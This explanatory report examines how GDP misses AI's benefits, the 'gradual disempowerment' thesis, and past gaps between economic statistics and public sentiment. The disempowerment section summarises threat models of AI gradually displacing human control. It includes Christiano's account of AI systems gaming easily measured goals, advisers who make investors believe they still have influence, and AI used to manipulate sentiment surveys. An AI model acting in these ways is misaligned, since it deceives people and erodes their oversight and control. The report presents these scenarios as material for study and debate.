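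People who hold this view are mainly concerned about the future. Earlier researchers found that the value of uncounted internet services was too small to explain the productivity slowdown of the past two decades. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so their effect on the economy was limited by how much people could do. AI that does the work itself would not have that limit, so official figures could miss much more.

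### Adding free services to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, propose a way to count free and new goods. The B stands for benefits. Their simpler version uses two formulas:

total income = GDP + m

GDP-B growth = (total income this year ÷ total income last year) ÷ price change

Here m is the extra income households would need to live as well without the free goods as with them. Suppose GDP rises from $1,000 billion to $1,030 billion, prices rise 2%, and a new free service appears that is worth $10 billion to its users. Ordinary real growth is 1.030 ÷ 1.02 − 1, or about 1%. GDP-B growth is 1.040 ÷ 1.02 − 1, or about 2%. If the service is still worth $10 billion the following year, it adds nothing further to growth.

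A second version starts from standard measures of welfare change and needs a reservation price, the price at which someone would stop using the service. When a new service is free and people use as much of it as they want, its estimated value is roughly half the reservation price times the amount they use, which is the area of the triangle under a straight demand line.

It is hard to estimate m because nobody sells the free version. The researchers use choice experiments, in which they offer each person a random sum of money to give up a service for a month and record the share who refuse at each amount. In a representative survey of American internet users, whose choices had real consequences for them, they estimated that Facebook had added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth. A similar experiment on smartphone cameras in a Dutch university laboratory led to an estimate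 of about 0.63 points a year for improvements in smartphones.

Some people object that free services aren't really free because users give their data and attention in return. In principle, the method allows for this, since someone who resents the adverts should accept less money to give up the service.

### What users say AI is worth to them

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. They fitted a smooth curve to the share who refused at each amount. The median valuation is the amount that half would refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

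| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18–64 (millions) | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus per year ($ billion) | 116 | 172 |

The total, called consumer surplus, is the mean times the number of users times twelve months. Consumer surplus is what people would be willing to pay for something minus what they pay. Nguyen's latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion, up 58% in a year. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, so by this estimate users keep most of the benefit.

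The total depends heavily on a minority of users. On the fitted curve, reconstructed from the published mean and median, about 29% of users value AI at more than $100 a month and account for over 90% of the surplus. If the researchers had capped the amounts at $100 instead of $500, the mean would have been about $38 and the total about $53 billion. A higher cap would have raised the total, since 12% of respondents refused even $500. Many users value AI very little, and in an earlier survey that Collis presented, 44% would have given it up for a month in exchange for $1.

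On these figures, the benefits of AI are about as concentrated as share ownership, but they go to different people. The best predictor of how much someone values AI is how often they use it, and income is only weakly related. This is the view's best argument against the idea that AI's gains go mainly to the wealthy, though the gains it counts are convenience and enjoyment as much as money.

The surveys also allow a rough check on the 94% price fall. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the mean valuation rose 27%, a large increase for eight months but far smaller than a 16-fold annual improvement in what a dollar buys. Between March and July 2026 valuations fell slightly, and all the growth in surplus came from new users. There are only three surveys, and many people use free versions, but so far the value of AI to consumers has grown far more slowly than its performance on tests.

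### The productivity J-curve

Uncounted investment inside firms may also make productivity look lower than it is. To use AI well, firms often have to reorganise their files, retrain staff and redesign how they work. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that accountants treat most of this spending as an ordinary running cost, although its benefits last for years. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, in a J-shaped curve.

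Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year. One year it takes ten people off their usual jobs to prepare the firm for AI, and sales drop to $9 million. Measured productivity falls 10%, although the firm has built a new system worth perhaps $1 million. Two years later the ten are back in their old jobs, everyone works 15% faster, and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 28% from its low point, but only 15% from its original level.

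For the economy as a whole, measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment is growing faster than output. To make measured growth one percentage point too low in a year, that investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP (roughly $330 billion) more than usual. Korinek and McKelvey put all American spending on AI computing in 2025 at $219 billion, up $129 billion from 2024. Firms may spend more on reorganising than on computing, so a full point isn't impossible, but it would require a very large amount of uncounted investment.

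The 2.1% rise in American productivity in the year to the third quarter of 2026 doesn't settle whether the economy is at the bottom of the J-curve or already climbing. Erik Brynjolfsson argues that it is climbing. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he pointed out that the government had revised job growth down by about 403,000 while GDP grew 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so output had grown with fewer workers than previously thought. The article adds that spending on data centres could explain the growth, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

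Other economists find smaller effects. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds a small increase, which he calls debatable. An early study of industry data, summarised in BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, links AI to higher productivity and less use of labour, but the link is weaker if the researchers assume a different date for when AI became widespread.

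The J-curve is reasonable and has a precedent. Economists in the 1980s and 1990s could not find the effect of computers in the productivity figures, but later research with better data showed that computers had contributed a great deal. The idea is hard to refute, though, because weak productivity can be read as the dip and strong productivity as the rise. A better test would be whether the industries that invested earliest in AI pull ahead of the rest in productivity.

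### What statisticians are doing about it

The international rules for national accounts changed in 2025 and now list AI as a separate type of software. Countries will adopt the new rules over several years. Diane Coyle, who had hoped for more, called the change "very incremental" in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*.

Coyle and Poquiz argue that listing AI separately in official statistics won't show how it transforms other industries. They compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what industries buy from one another would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Surveys also miss much of the change because they typically ask whether a firm uses AI, not how much or what for. Coyle and Poquiz would like statisticians to collect much more information about the tasks people do at work and how long they take, and to judge public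 services by their results.

Official work on measuring AI in 2026 has mostly focused on how much is spent producing it. The U.S. national accounts have no line for AI. In June, Arora (2026), who directs the Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year, covering data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. In September, Britain's Office for National Statistics set out plans for a similar account in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which acknowledges that existing figures cannot fully isolate AI's effect. These accounts should show more clearly how much of GDP comes from building AI, but they won't show what a free chatbot is worth to a household.

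### Consumer surplus and the public mood

Even by the researchers' own figures, the missing benefits are small compared with the economy. Consumer surplus from AI grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, about 0.2% of GDP, so counting it would have raised that year's growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points. Total pay would be $1.2 trillion a year higher if workers had kept their 2019 share of GDP, and the full $183 billion surplus is about 15% of that amount.

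Surplus also isn't money people can spend. The household that drops its tax adviser has $200 more to spend, but someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot has no extra money. For the median user, the surplus is worth about $138 a year, and much of it may be convenience. None of the five questions behind the Michigan index would pick up a benefit like this, so people's lives could improve somewhat without the index changing.

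That also means uncounted benefits can't explain why the index fell. Free maps, video calls and social media spread quickly between 2005 and 2019, and smartphones improved every year, yet the misery line fitted sentiment well throughout. If AI has made people better off in ways GDP misses, their pessimism is slightly harder to explain.

The valuations are uncertain. Unlike the Facebook experiment, the AI surveys were hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up. People also tend to ask for more money to part with something than they would pay to get it, and only a quarter of the respondents had a paid subscription. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, objects that about half of respondents use AI for work, and that this value belongs in business accounts. The estimates could also be too low, because the total leaves out everyone over 64 and losing AI for a year might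 hurt users more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

A deeper problem is that people may pay to keep something they would rather nobody had. Suppose ten equally good applicants compete for one job and all use AI to polish their letters. Each might want $50 to give it up while the other nine keep it, so a survey would record $500 of surplus. But if nobody had AI, each applicant would still have a one-in-ten chance of getting the job. The survey measures only how much people value their own access, so it can't separate this kind of advantage from a real gain. It is unknown how much of the $183 billion comes from such advantages.

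Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if AI systems shape what people want as well as supplying it, people's choices become weaker evidence of what is good for them. The estimates also leave out harms such as addiction or the loss of skills. Brookings adds harms to privacy and security, and the income that writers and artists may lose when companies train AI on their work.

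People can also value a tool and worry about what it will do to them. In the March 2026 survey, about one in five AI users thought it at least somewhat likely that their job would be automated. The amount of money they would want for giving up a chatbot for a month doesn't reflect that worry.

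## The view that growth detached from people is an early sign of disempowerment

Economists who argue about uncounted benefits or unequal gains usually assume that the economy will keep needing people. Some AI safety researchers doubt this. If AI does most of the work, and firms sell mostly to other firms that run on AI, output could keep growing while people's wishes have less and less influence on what the economy produces. Growth that people don't feel would then be an early symptom of a loss of influence, possibly a permanent one. The argument is coherent, and much of it survives the objections that economists raised in 2026, but it predicts less about public sentiment than one might expect.

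### Why economies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why an economy gives people what they want. In its example of a cup of coffee, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas mostly work for their own pay, not out of concern for whoever drinks it. The drinker gets the coffee because they have money, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. By the measure the paper cites, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers' pay for over a century, though other measures have drifted down since 2001. The economy is therefore mostly people producing things for other people.

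People influence the economy through their work and spending. They can do this deliberately, by going on strike, boycotting a company or buying from firms they approve of. They also do it without trying, because a firm that pays too little loses its workers and a firm that makes things nobody wants loses its customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that it is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

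This arrangement survived earlier technologies because each one automated a narrow set of tasks and people moved to others. The calculator took over arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate. AI may be able to make those decisions too. If it does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers will have no obvious jobs to move to, and they will lose their wages and therefore most of their influence as buyers.

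The economy can come to depend less on people without anyone planning it. A firm that has a person check every decision will tend to lose business to one that doesn't. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, while an accountant takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes on people and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, but few such rules apply to software. People also stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to do. A student who expects AI to replace accountants within ten years is unlikely to spend four of those years qualifying, and as accountants become scarce, firms have more reason to automate the work.

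Kulveit and colleagues sketch a scenario, inspired by earlier economic simulations, in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The sketch is only an illustration, but if the pattern is right, people could be earning more than ever shortly before their work lost most of its value, so strong wage figures would be poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

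### Growth with a shrinking share for people

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a year, of which 95 serve people and 5 serve AI operations, such as data centres and the power stations that supply them. The part that serves people stays flat, while the AI part grows 50% a year.

| Year | Serves people | Serves AI operations | Total output | Growth (%) | People's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
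| 0 | 95 | 5.0 | 100.0 | | 95 |
| 1 | 95 | 7.5 | 102.5 | 2.5 | 93 |
| 2 | 95 | 11.3 | 106.3 | 3.7 | 89 |
| 3 | 95 | 16.9 | 111.9 | 5.3 | 85 |
| 4 | 95 | 25.3 | 120.3 | 7.5 | 79 |
| 5 | 95 | 38.0 | 133.0 | 10.5 | 71 |

In the first year the growth rate looks ordinary. After five years, output has risen by a third, growth has passed 10% a year, and people's share of output has dropped to about 71%. Economists reading the GDP figures would call this an extraordinary boom, although nobody's life has improved.

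The growth rate is also a poor measure of how people are doing. If the part of the economy that serves people had grown 2% a year, they would have 105 units after five years, and total output would have grown 11.5% in the fifth year. If that part had shrunk 2% a year, they would have 86 units, and output would have grown 9.7% in the fifth year. People would be about 10% richer in the first case and about 10% poorer in the second, but the headline growth rates would differ by less than two percentage points.

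Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Under it, people keep their wealth and may even gain, through shares, government payments or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of the economy and make fewer of its decisions. The economy could appear to be "thriving by traditional metrics" while a growing part of its output had nothing to do with human needs. They consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own goals.

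The economist Pascual Restrepo has a model in which pay's share of the economy vanishes in much this way. Restrepo (2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In the long run output depends on the total of computing power and human labour. A simplified version of the result is

labour share = H ÷ (C + H)

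where C is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to do all the work that people do. When C equals H, workers receive half of the income. When C is nine times H they receive 10%, and when it is 99 times H they receive 1%. An hour's pay settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace it. In this simplified version, pay need not fall at all while its share of the economy heads towards zero.

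Absolute disempowerment is the harsher outcome, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. It could happen if AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a computing firm can earn 50 cents from each one after its other costs, so it will pay up to 50 cents. If the supply of electricity can't grow and the price rises to 40 cents, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $360 instead of $135. Measured output may still rise, because the electricity has moved to a use that earns more. New power stations would eventually bring the price down, so the danger is greater for resources in fixed supply, such as land.

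Firms might also stop making some of the things people need because they can earn more by supplying AI operations. Kulveit and colleagues expect goods that take a lot of land or energy to become expensive first, while anything made mainly by thinking, such as entertainment, could become very cheap.

This assumes that one can tell which output serves people, which is often impossible at present. GDP counts the construction of a data centre as investment whether the centre answers people's questions or serves only other machines. Most computing today still goes into something that a person or a firm with human customers pays for, so fast growth in AI investment doesn't by itself show that the economy is drifting away from people.

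### Optimising what people can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument nearly six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is much better at reaching goals that can be measured quickly than goals that are hard to measure, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best. It can raise a person's reported satisfaction more easily than it can help them live a good life, and raise their wealth on paper more easily than their actual control over resources.

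For a while, pursuing one kind of goal also serves the other. A police force that wants fewer complaints will mostly have to prevent crime. It can also make the complaint form longer or persuade people that they are safe. Officers choosing among ten ideas may well find that an honest one works best, but an AI system that tries ten million is more likely to find that the best one exploits the difference between complaints and crime. Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and improve the measures, until the economy becomes too complicated for them to keep up.

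GDP is one of the measures that could diverge from what people want in this way, though Christiano doesn't name it. In *What failure looks like*, one of the easily measured goals is to "appear to be prosperous", and countries that slow down to regain control fall behind economically and militarily. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, GDP doesn't reflect people's loss of influence. Christiano's account adds that firms and governments use AI to make the economy look good, so the figures could become less reliable as they improve.

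Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from AI, objected in the comments on the essay that such a halfway state would be unstable. He argued that if AI systems are fairly trustworthy, people will use them to build more trustworthy ones and undo the damage, and that otherwise people will lose control altogether. Christiano had already said there that the period could seem quite brief to an observer, and that what people monitor could still look fine after things had gone wrong. If so, a slow-moving indicator such as the sentiment gap would have little time to be useful.

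### Ghost GDP

The idea of growth without people reached a much larger audience in February 2026, when the analysis firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay was written by the firm's founder, James van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah (Brady, 2026). In the preface, they call it a scenario and not a prediction, according to OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on how AI wrecked the economy because it worked as well as its supporters had hoped.

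*'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts the scenario, in which firms replace office workers with AI and earn record profits. Office workers hold about half of American jobs and account for roughly three-quarters of discretionary spending, so sales fall. Firms respond by cutting more jobs and buying more AI. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak, and professionals with excellent credit records can no longer pay their mortgages. Van Geelen and Shah point out that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, and they call the output that AI produces "ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households.

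Share prices fell in the week after the essay spread, and economists quickly replied. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) that ghost GDP can't exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If a cluster of chips does the work of 10,000 office workers, the owner of the chips receives the revenue. In the scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, so ten percentage points go to the owners of capital, who spend some of that income and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment, including the data centres in the scenario.

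Albrecht is right that the income has to go to someone. But output also equals income in a depression, so this identity doesn't rule out a slump. Whether one happens depends on what the owners do with the money. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 40 cents. If ten points of national income move from workers to owners, consumption falls by five points, or about $1.65 trillion a year in today's American economy. Extra investment, government spending or exports would have to replace that spending. This would not happen automatically, because the amount is more than seven times what Americans spent on AI computing in 2025, although the shift would presumably take several years.

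Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a similar reply that Frank Flight wrote for the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argues that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and owners spend none of their profits, whereas they will reinvest, distribute or spend them, or pay them in tax. The example above suggests that the second condition is too strong, since the scenario only requires that owners spend a good deal less than workers and that investment fails to make up the difference.

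Flight also thinks computing power would hold the process back. If firms tried to replace office workers quickly, demand for computing would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. That could slow replacement for a while, but the cost of a given level of AI performance has lately been falling by around 94% a year, so the wage at which a person is cheaper than AI keeps falling.

Albrecht's other main reply is that people would still have work to do because of comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. When an AI provides the care a person could give in an hour, it gives up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding. Less coding is therefore lost when people do the caring, even though AI is better at both.

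Kulveit answered this kind of reasoning in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. The example assumes that an AI caring for a patient can't code at the same time. If the owner can start another copy, the care costs only what it takes to run that copy. If that is $1, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 for the same care, and at that wage arranging to hire someone may cost more than the work is worth. People would still have a comparative advantage in some work, but they couldn't live on the pay. Restrepo's model puts the same ceiling on pay. Albrecht's reply works as long as computing is scarce or AI is a poor substitute for people, and he limits his claim to the period around 2028.

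The accounting argument therefore weakens Citrini's scenario more than that of Kulveit and colleagues, who never say that the income disappears. If the owners of AI companies receive a growing share of income and invest it in more computing, output and income stay equal, and consumption becomes a smaller part of the economy every year without a crash being necessary. The table above shows this pattern.

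### Owners, voters and buyers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a harder objection to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people may stop earning wages but by default will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, their owners can make more copies until those wages barely cover the cost of running them. If AI systems grew rich anyway, governments could tax more than half of what they earned. On this account, the danger is that a few people will hold most of the power, and the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

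One reply is that legal ownership may not amount to control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more valuable shares but whose advisers only make them believe they are having an effect. Kulveit adds that a property right is often just a row in a database, which is worth something only as long as the state chooses to enforce it.

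These replies show that owners could lose control, but not that they would. The aristocracy lost out to other people, who held better assets, and a modern investor can buy shares in the new industry as easily as in the old one. The objection from ownership therefore seems fairly strong for humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to most households, because the richest fifth own nearly all the shares. A family that lives on wages is in much the same position whether machines or a few thousand shareholders control the economy. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes roughly this point, arguing that labour-replacing AI gives society less reason to care about people and entrenches those who already have power.

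Voters could still insist on a share of AI output. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that governments could direct payments to those who lose their jobs. In the fifth year of the table, a 50% tax on the 38 units of AI output would give people another 19 units, for a total of 114. That is 20% more than they started with, which would comfortably prevent absolute disempowerment. But to keep people's share at its original 95%, the tax would have to rise from 32% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. The tax would also slow the growth of AI output, since AI's owners would have less to invest.

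Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could rely on such a tax for long. Governments now need productive citizens because most tax revenue comes from their work. If that revenue comes from AI companies instead, a government loses less by ignoring the public, while the public depends on the government for income. The researchers call this shifting the burden, because people would solve an economic problem by trusting the state just as it had less reason to serve them.

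People who hold this view compare economies where growth is detached from people to rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, also makes this comparison and claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. Their citizens' situation looks much more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment. Norway has also prospered from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any, and it remains one. So the timing of an AI tax may matter a great deal, and *Position* argues that governments should pass one before they lose the incentive to do so.

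People's power as buyers is the remaining defence. Firms will compete to serve people as long as people have money, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends this to culture, since people will choose the films, advice and AI companions that seem to do them good. But firms compete for buyers in proportion to what they spend, and in the table people's share of the market falls from 95% to 71% over five years. Competition also rewards owners who let AI make money with no supervision. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses that point to argue that AI systems don't need to own anything for firms to compete well. That is true, but it also means that people can give up most decisions while keeping ownership.

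Several critics also expect people to have time to react, because a slow change gives governments years to study it, and they could use AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, culture and the state weaken one another. AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and persuasion, and a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind the others. Little is known about how strong these pressures would be. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* fairly criticizes the researchers for giving few concrete cases of a government or company being forced into a choice that harms everyone, including its own leaders.

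The whole argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. That assumption looks safer at the end of 2026 than it did in January 2025, but the argument also requires firms and governments to hand over decisions to AI, which could happen much more slowly than AI improves.

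### What the view predicts about sentiment

Kulveit and colleagues don't forecast public sentiment, so anyone who wants to use its divergence from economic statistics as a warning has to work out how sentiment would change. That prediction differs a good deal between scenarios.

Relative disempowerment may produce no gap between economic statistics and sentiment, because people's incomes hold steady or rise and the Michigan survey has no questions about their influence. Someone who receives a generous basic income in a booming economy should answer the survey positively.

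Absolute disempowerment would make people unhappy, but it might not open much of a gap between sentiment and the statistics. Its early sign would be rising prices for essentials such as energy, housing and food. These make up about half of the CPI, so official inflation would rise and the misery line would predict lower sentiment too. A gap would open mainly if falling prices elsewhere offset the increase. Suppose a household spends half its budget on essentials, whose prices rise 8%, and half on things that AI makes cheaper, whose prices fall 6%. The index rises only 1%, and economists would expect a contented public. Morris's measure of excess prices would pick up this squeeze better than the CPI does. But things that AI can make cheaper still account for far less than half of the real basket.

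The crash Citrini describes would be obvious without a sentiment survey. With unemployment at 10.2% and no inflation, the misery line predicts sentiment of about 73, close to what Americans reported in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Actual sentiment in December 2026 was much lower, at 55.7, even though unemployment was 4%. The mass unemployment that ghost GDP depends on is therefore not what is depressing Americans.

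Christiano comes closest to describing a public mood. He expects people to get richer for a while, but many to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" and to support populist reforms that are mostly badly aimed. Meanwhile, experts would argue in good faith about whether things are getting better or worse. This sounds like 2026, but also like many other periods of discontent, and the Americans who answer the Michigan survey have a fairly specific complaint, which is mostly about prices.

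Christiano's argument also implies that a closing gap could be falsely reassuring. Reported satisfaction is one of his examples of a measure that is easier to raise than what it measures. A government worried about a poor sentiment index could use AI to find messages that improve survey answers, and companies could do the same with their customers. Measured sentiment might then recover and the gap close while people's control over the economy kept shrinking.

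## Whether gaps of this kind have given warning before

A gap between economic statistics and public sentiment can be a false alarm, and its closing can be falsely reassuring. Earlier gaps can help us judge how seriously to take the present one. Sentiment has a long record of forecasting recessions and consumer spending, but it has forecast them poorly since 2022. For deeper kinds of trouble, the evidence comes from a few historical cases. Some are striking, but hardly anyone could have recognized the warning at the time, and researchers looked for it because something had gone wrong.

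### Recessions and consumer spending

Central bank economists follow sentiment surveys because the results arrive early. The University of Michigan publishes its final index around the end of each month, weeks before the government releases that month's spending figures. If worried households are about to cut back, their survey answers should show it first.

Gaps of this kind have sometimes given warning of a recession. The Michigan consumer sentiment index fell from 107.6 in November 2000 to 90.6 in February 2001, and a recession began in March. It fell from 96.9 to 75.5 during 2007, and a much worse recession began that December. But it also fell 15 points in the two months after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and 18 points between May and August 2011 while Congress fought over the federal debt limit. No recession followed either time. In February 2020, when the pandemic recession began, the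 index was at 101, close to its highest level since 2004.

A fairer test is whether sentiment adds anything to what forecasters already know. They start with a formula such as

next quarter's spending growth = a + b × (recent spending growth) + c × (recent income growth)

and then add a sentiment index to see whether the errors shrink. In 1994 the economists Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox found that the Michigan index added little. Four years later Bram and Ludvigson found that the Conference Board's index did add something, but mostly in the 1980s.

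José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols of the Kansas City Fed repeated the exercise in *Forecasting with Feelings* in May 2025, when sentiment had been falling for months. They fitted the formula to data from 1967 to 2019 to exclude the pandemic's wild swings. They then made six versions that added different combinations of the Michigan and Conference Board indexes, and averaged the six forecasts. Over thirty years, the forecasts with and without sentiment were nearly the same, both one quarter and four quarters ahead. For the next two quarters of 2025, they differed by less than half a percentage point, and neither showed a sharp contraction. Consumption grew about 2% that year.

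The Chicago Fed economists used the Michigan index to forecast spending growth of 1.3% in the year to October 2026, which also looks too low. Spending grew about 1% between July and September alone, so the forecast would be right only if spending had barely grown in the other nine months.

The largest false alarm began in 2022. Sentiment hit a record low that June, but no recession followed. In the interview *Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on Vibes vs Data* (Scanlon, 2026), Goolsbee said that big drops in sentiment had historically meant a recession was beginning, but that the question had now mostly "resolved in favor of the hard numbers". He wouldn't discard the sentiment data, but he now ranks it below unemployment, vacancies, layoffs, hiring and retail spending. He thinks it may be more useful as a measure of what people expect, because few forward-looking figures come from the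 households that make the decisions.

This record gives little support for using sentiment to predict the next quarter, but it is weaker evidence about slower dangers. The forecasting tests measure whether unhappy people go on to spend less. People worried about growth that bypasses most of the population have a different fear, that total spending will hold up while many households do badly.

### Egypt and Tunisia before 2011

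The best-known case of economic growth diverging from people's experience before a crisis is the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. In the five years before it, GDP grew about 6% a year in Egypt and 4.5% in Tunisia, according to the World Bank's *Eruptions of Popular Anger*. Extreme poverty was low, and inequality in household spending had fallen in both countries during the 2000s. Gallup later noted that Tunisia had risen from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking in a single year. In 2010, Tunisia ranked 118th of 177 countries on the Failed States Index, where first is the most fragile.

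Meanwhile, people's ratings of their own lives had fallen sharply. Gallup asks people to rate their lives, now and in five years' time, on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), and classes those who give high ratings as "thriving". Clifton and Morales, in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains*, reported that the share of people who were thriving had fallen 17 points in Egypt since 2005, to 12%, and 10 points in Tunisia since 2008. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people a year face to face in each country at first, and 2,000 from 2009, so these falls are far larger than sampling error.

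In *Unhappy Development*, Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues (2018) tried to explain the decline using Gallup's interviews with 25,244 people in ten countries of the Middle East and North Africa in 2009 and 2010. They estimated how much lower people with a given complaint rated their lives, after allowing for income, work, education, age and other characteristics. People dissatisfied with their standard of living rated their lives 1.24 points lower than those who were satisfied. The unemployed rated theirs 0.34 points lower than people with full-time jobs, and those who thought hard work wasn't rewarded rated theirs 0.22 points lower than those who thought it was. Dissatisfaction with personal freedom made no clear difference after allowing for the other complaints.

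Between 2009 and 2010, the average rating fell 0.56 points in Egypt, Tunisia, Syria and Yemen, the four countries with data that had the most intense uprisings, compared with 0.28 points across all ten countries. Weighted by the number of respondents, these figures imply a fall of only about 0.1 points in the other six. Arampatzi and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the decline to worse conditions, above all dissatisfaction with living standards, and the rest to changes in how much each complaint mattered to people.

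One explanation they discuss is Albert Hirschman's "tunnel effect". Drivers stuck in a two-lane tunnel feel hopeful when the other lane begins to move, because they expect theirs to move soon. If it stays blocked, they become angry. Young Arabs were better educated than their parents and expected better jobs, but the gains from economic reform went largely to people with connections.

The World Bank's *Middle class frustration that fueled the Arab Spring* (2015) overstates the case for Egypt when it says that the dissatisfaction showed in surveys of people's perceptions but not in objective data. A table in the World Bank's own book shows that average household consumption there fell between 2004 and 2009, by 4.0% a year for the poorest 40% of people and 1.6% for the middle 40%, while GDP per head rose. So at least part of the Egyptian paradox is a conflict between two official sources, the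 national accounts and the household surveys, and people's ratings of their lives matched the surveys. In Tunisia, consumption rose for the bottom and middle groups, so the puzzle remains there.

Gallup finished its 2010 interviews in late October, about seven weeks before the protests began in Tunisia, but Clifton and Morales did not publish their article until February 2011, after the Tunisian government had fallen. According to HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose*, Egypt's largest drop in well-being had already come between 2007 and 2008, so an analyst who had read it as a sign of imminent revolt would have been wrong for at least two years.

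The analyst would also have had trouble picking the right country. Among the ten countries in Arampatzi and colleagues' sample, Tunisia had the fourth-highest average rating for 2009 and 2010, above Morocco, Iraq and the Palestinian territories. Egypt's rating was about the same as that of Morocco, where the economy was growing about 5% a year and the king survived the protests. Changes in ratings distinguish the countries that had uprisings from the others better than average ratings do, but researchers made that comparison years later. They caution that unhappiness leads to political action only when people see a chance of change.

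Wider evidence suggests that the link was not just apparent in hindsight. *Subjective Well‐Being and Peaceful Uprisings* (Witte, Burger and Ianchovichina, 2020) covers 119 countries from 2007 to 2014, including the many that had no uprising. It found that dissatisfaction with life made peaceful uprisings more likely, even after allowing for the objective measures that researchers normally use. Dissatisfaction did not make violent uprisings more likely. This is the strongest support in the literature for treating a gap between statistics and experience as a warning. However, the data include the Arab Spring itself, and the chance of an uprising can rise and still be small.

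### Lost hope and deaths of despair

In the United States, a loss of hope may have come before a rise in deaths. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported in 2015 that the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 rose between 1999 and 2013, after decades of decline, while rates in other rich countries kept falling. It rose by 34 deaths per 100,000 people, and by 134 among those with no more than a high school education. Suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease accounted for much of the increase, and Case and Deaton later called deaths from these causes "deaths of despair". GDP per head rose over the same period.

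Carol Graham, an economist at Brookings, and Sergio Pinto found in Gallup surveys that poor white Americans were much less optimistic about their future than poor black Americans, and that places with less optimism had more premature deaths. These comparisons can't show whether the low optimism came before the deaths, since living among early deaths could also make people less hopeful.

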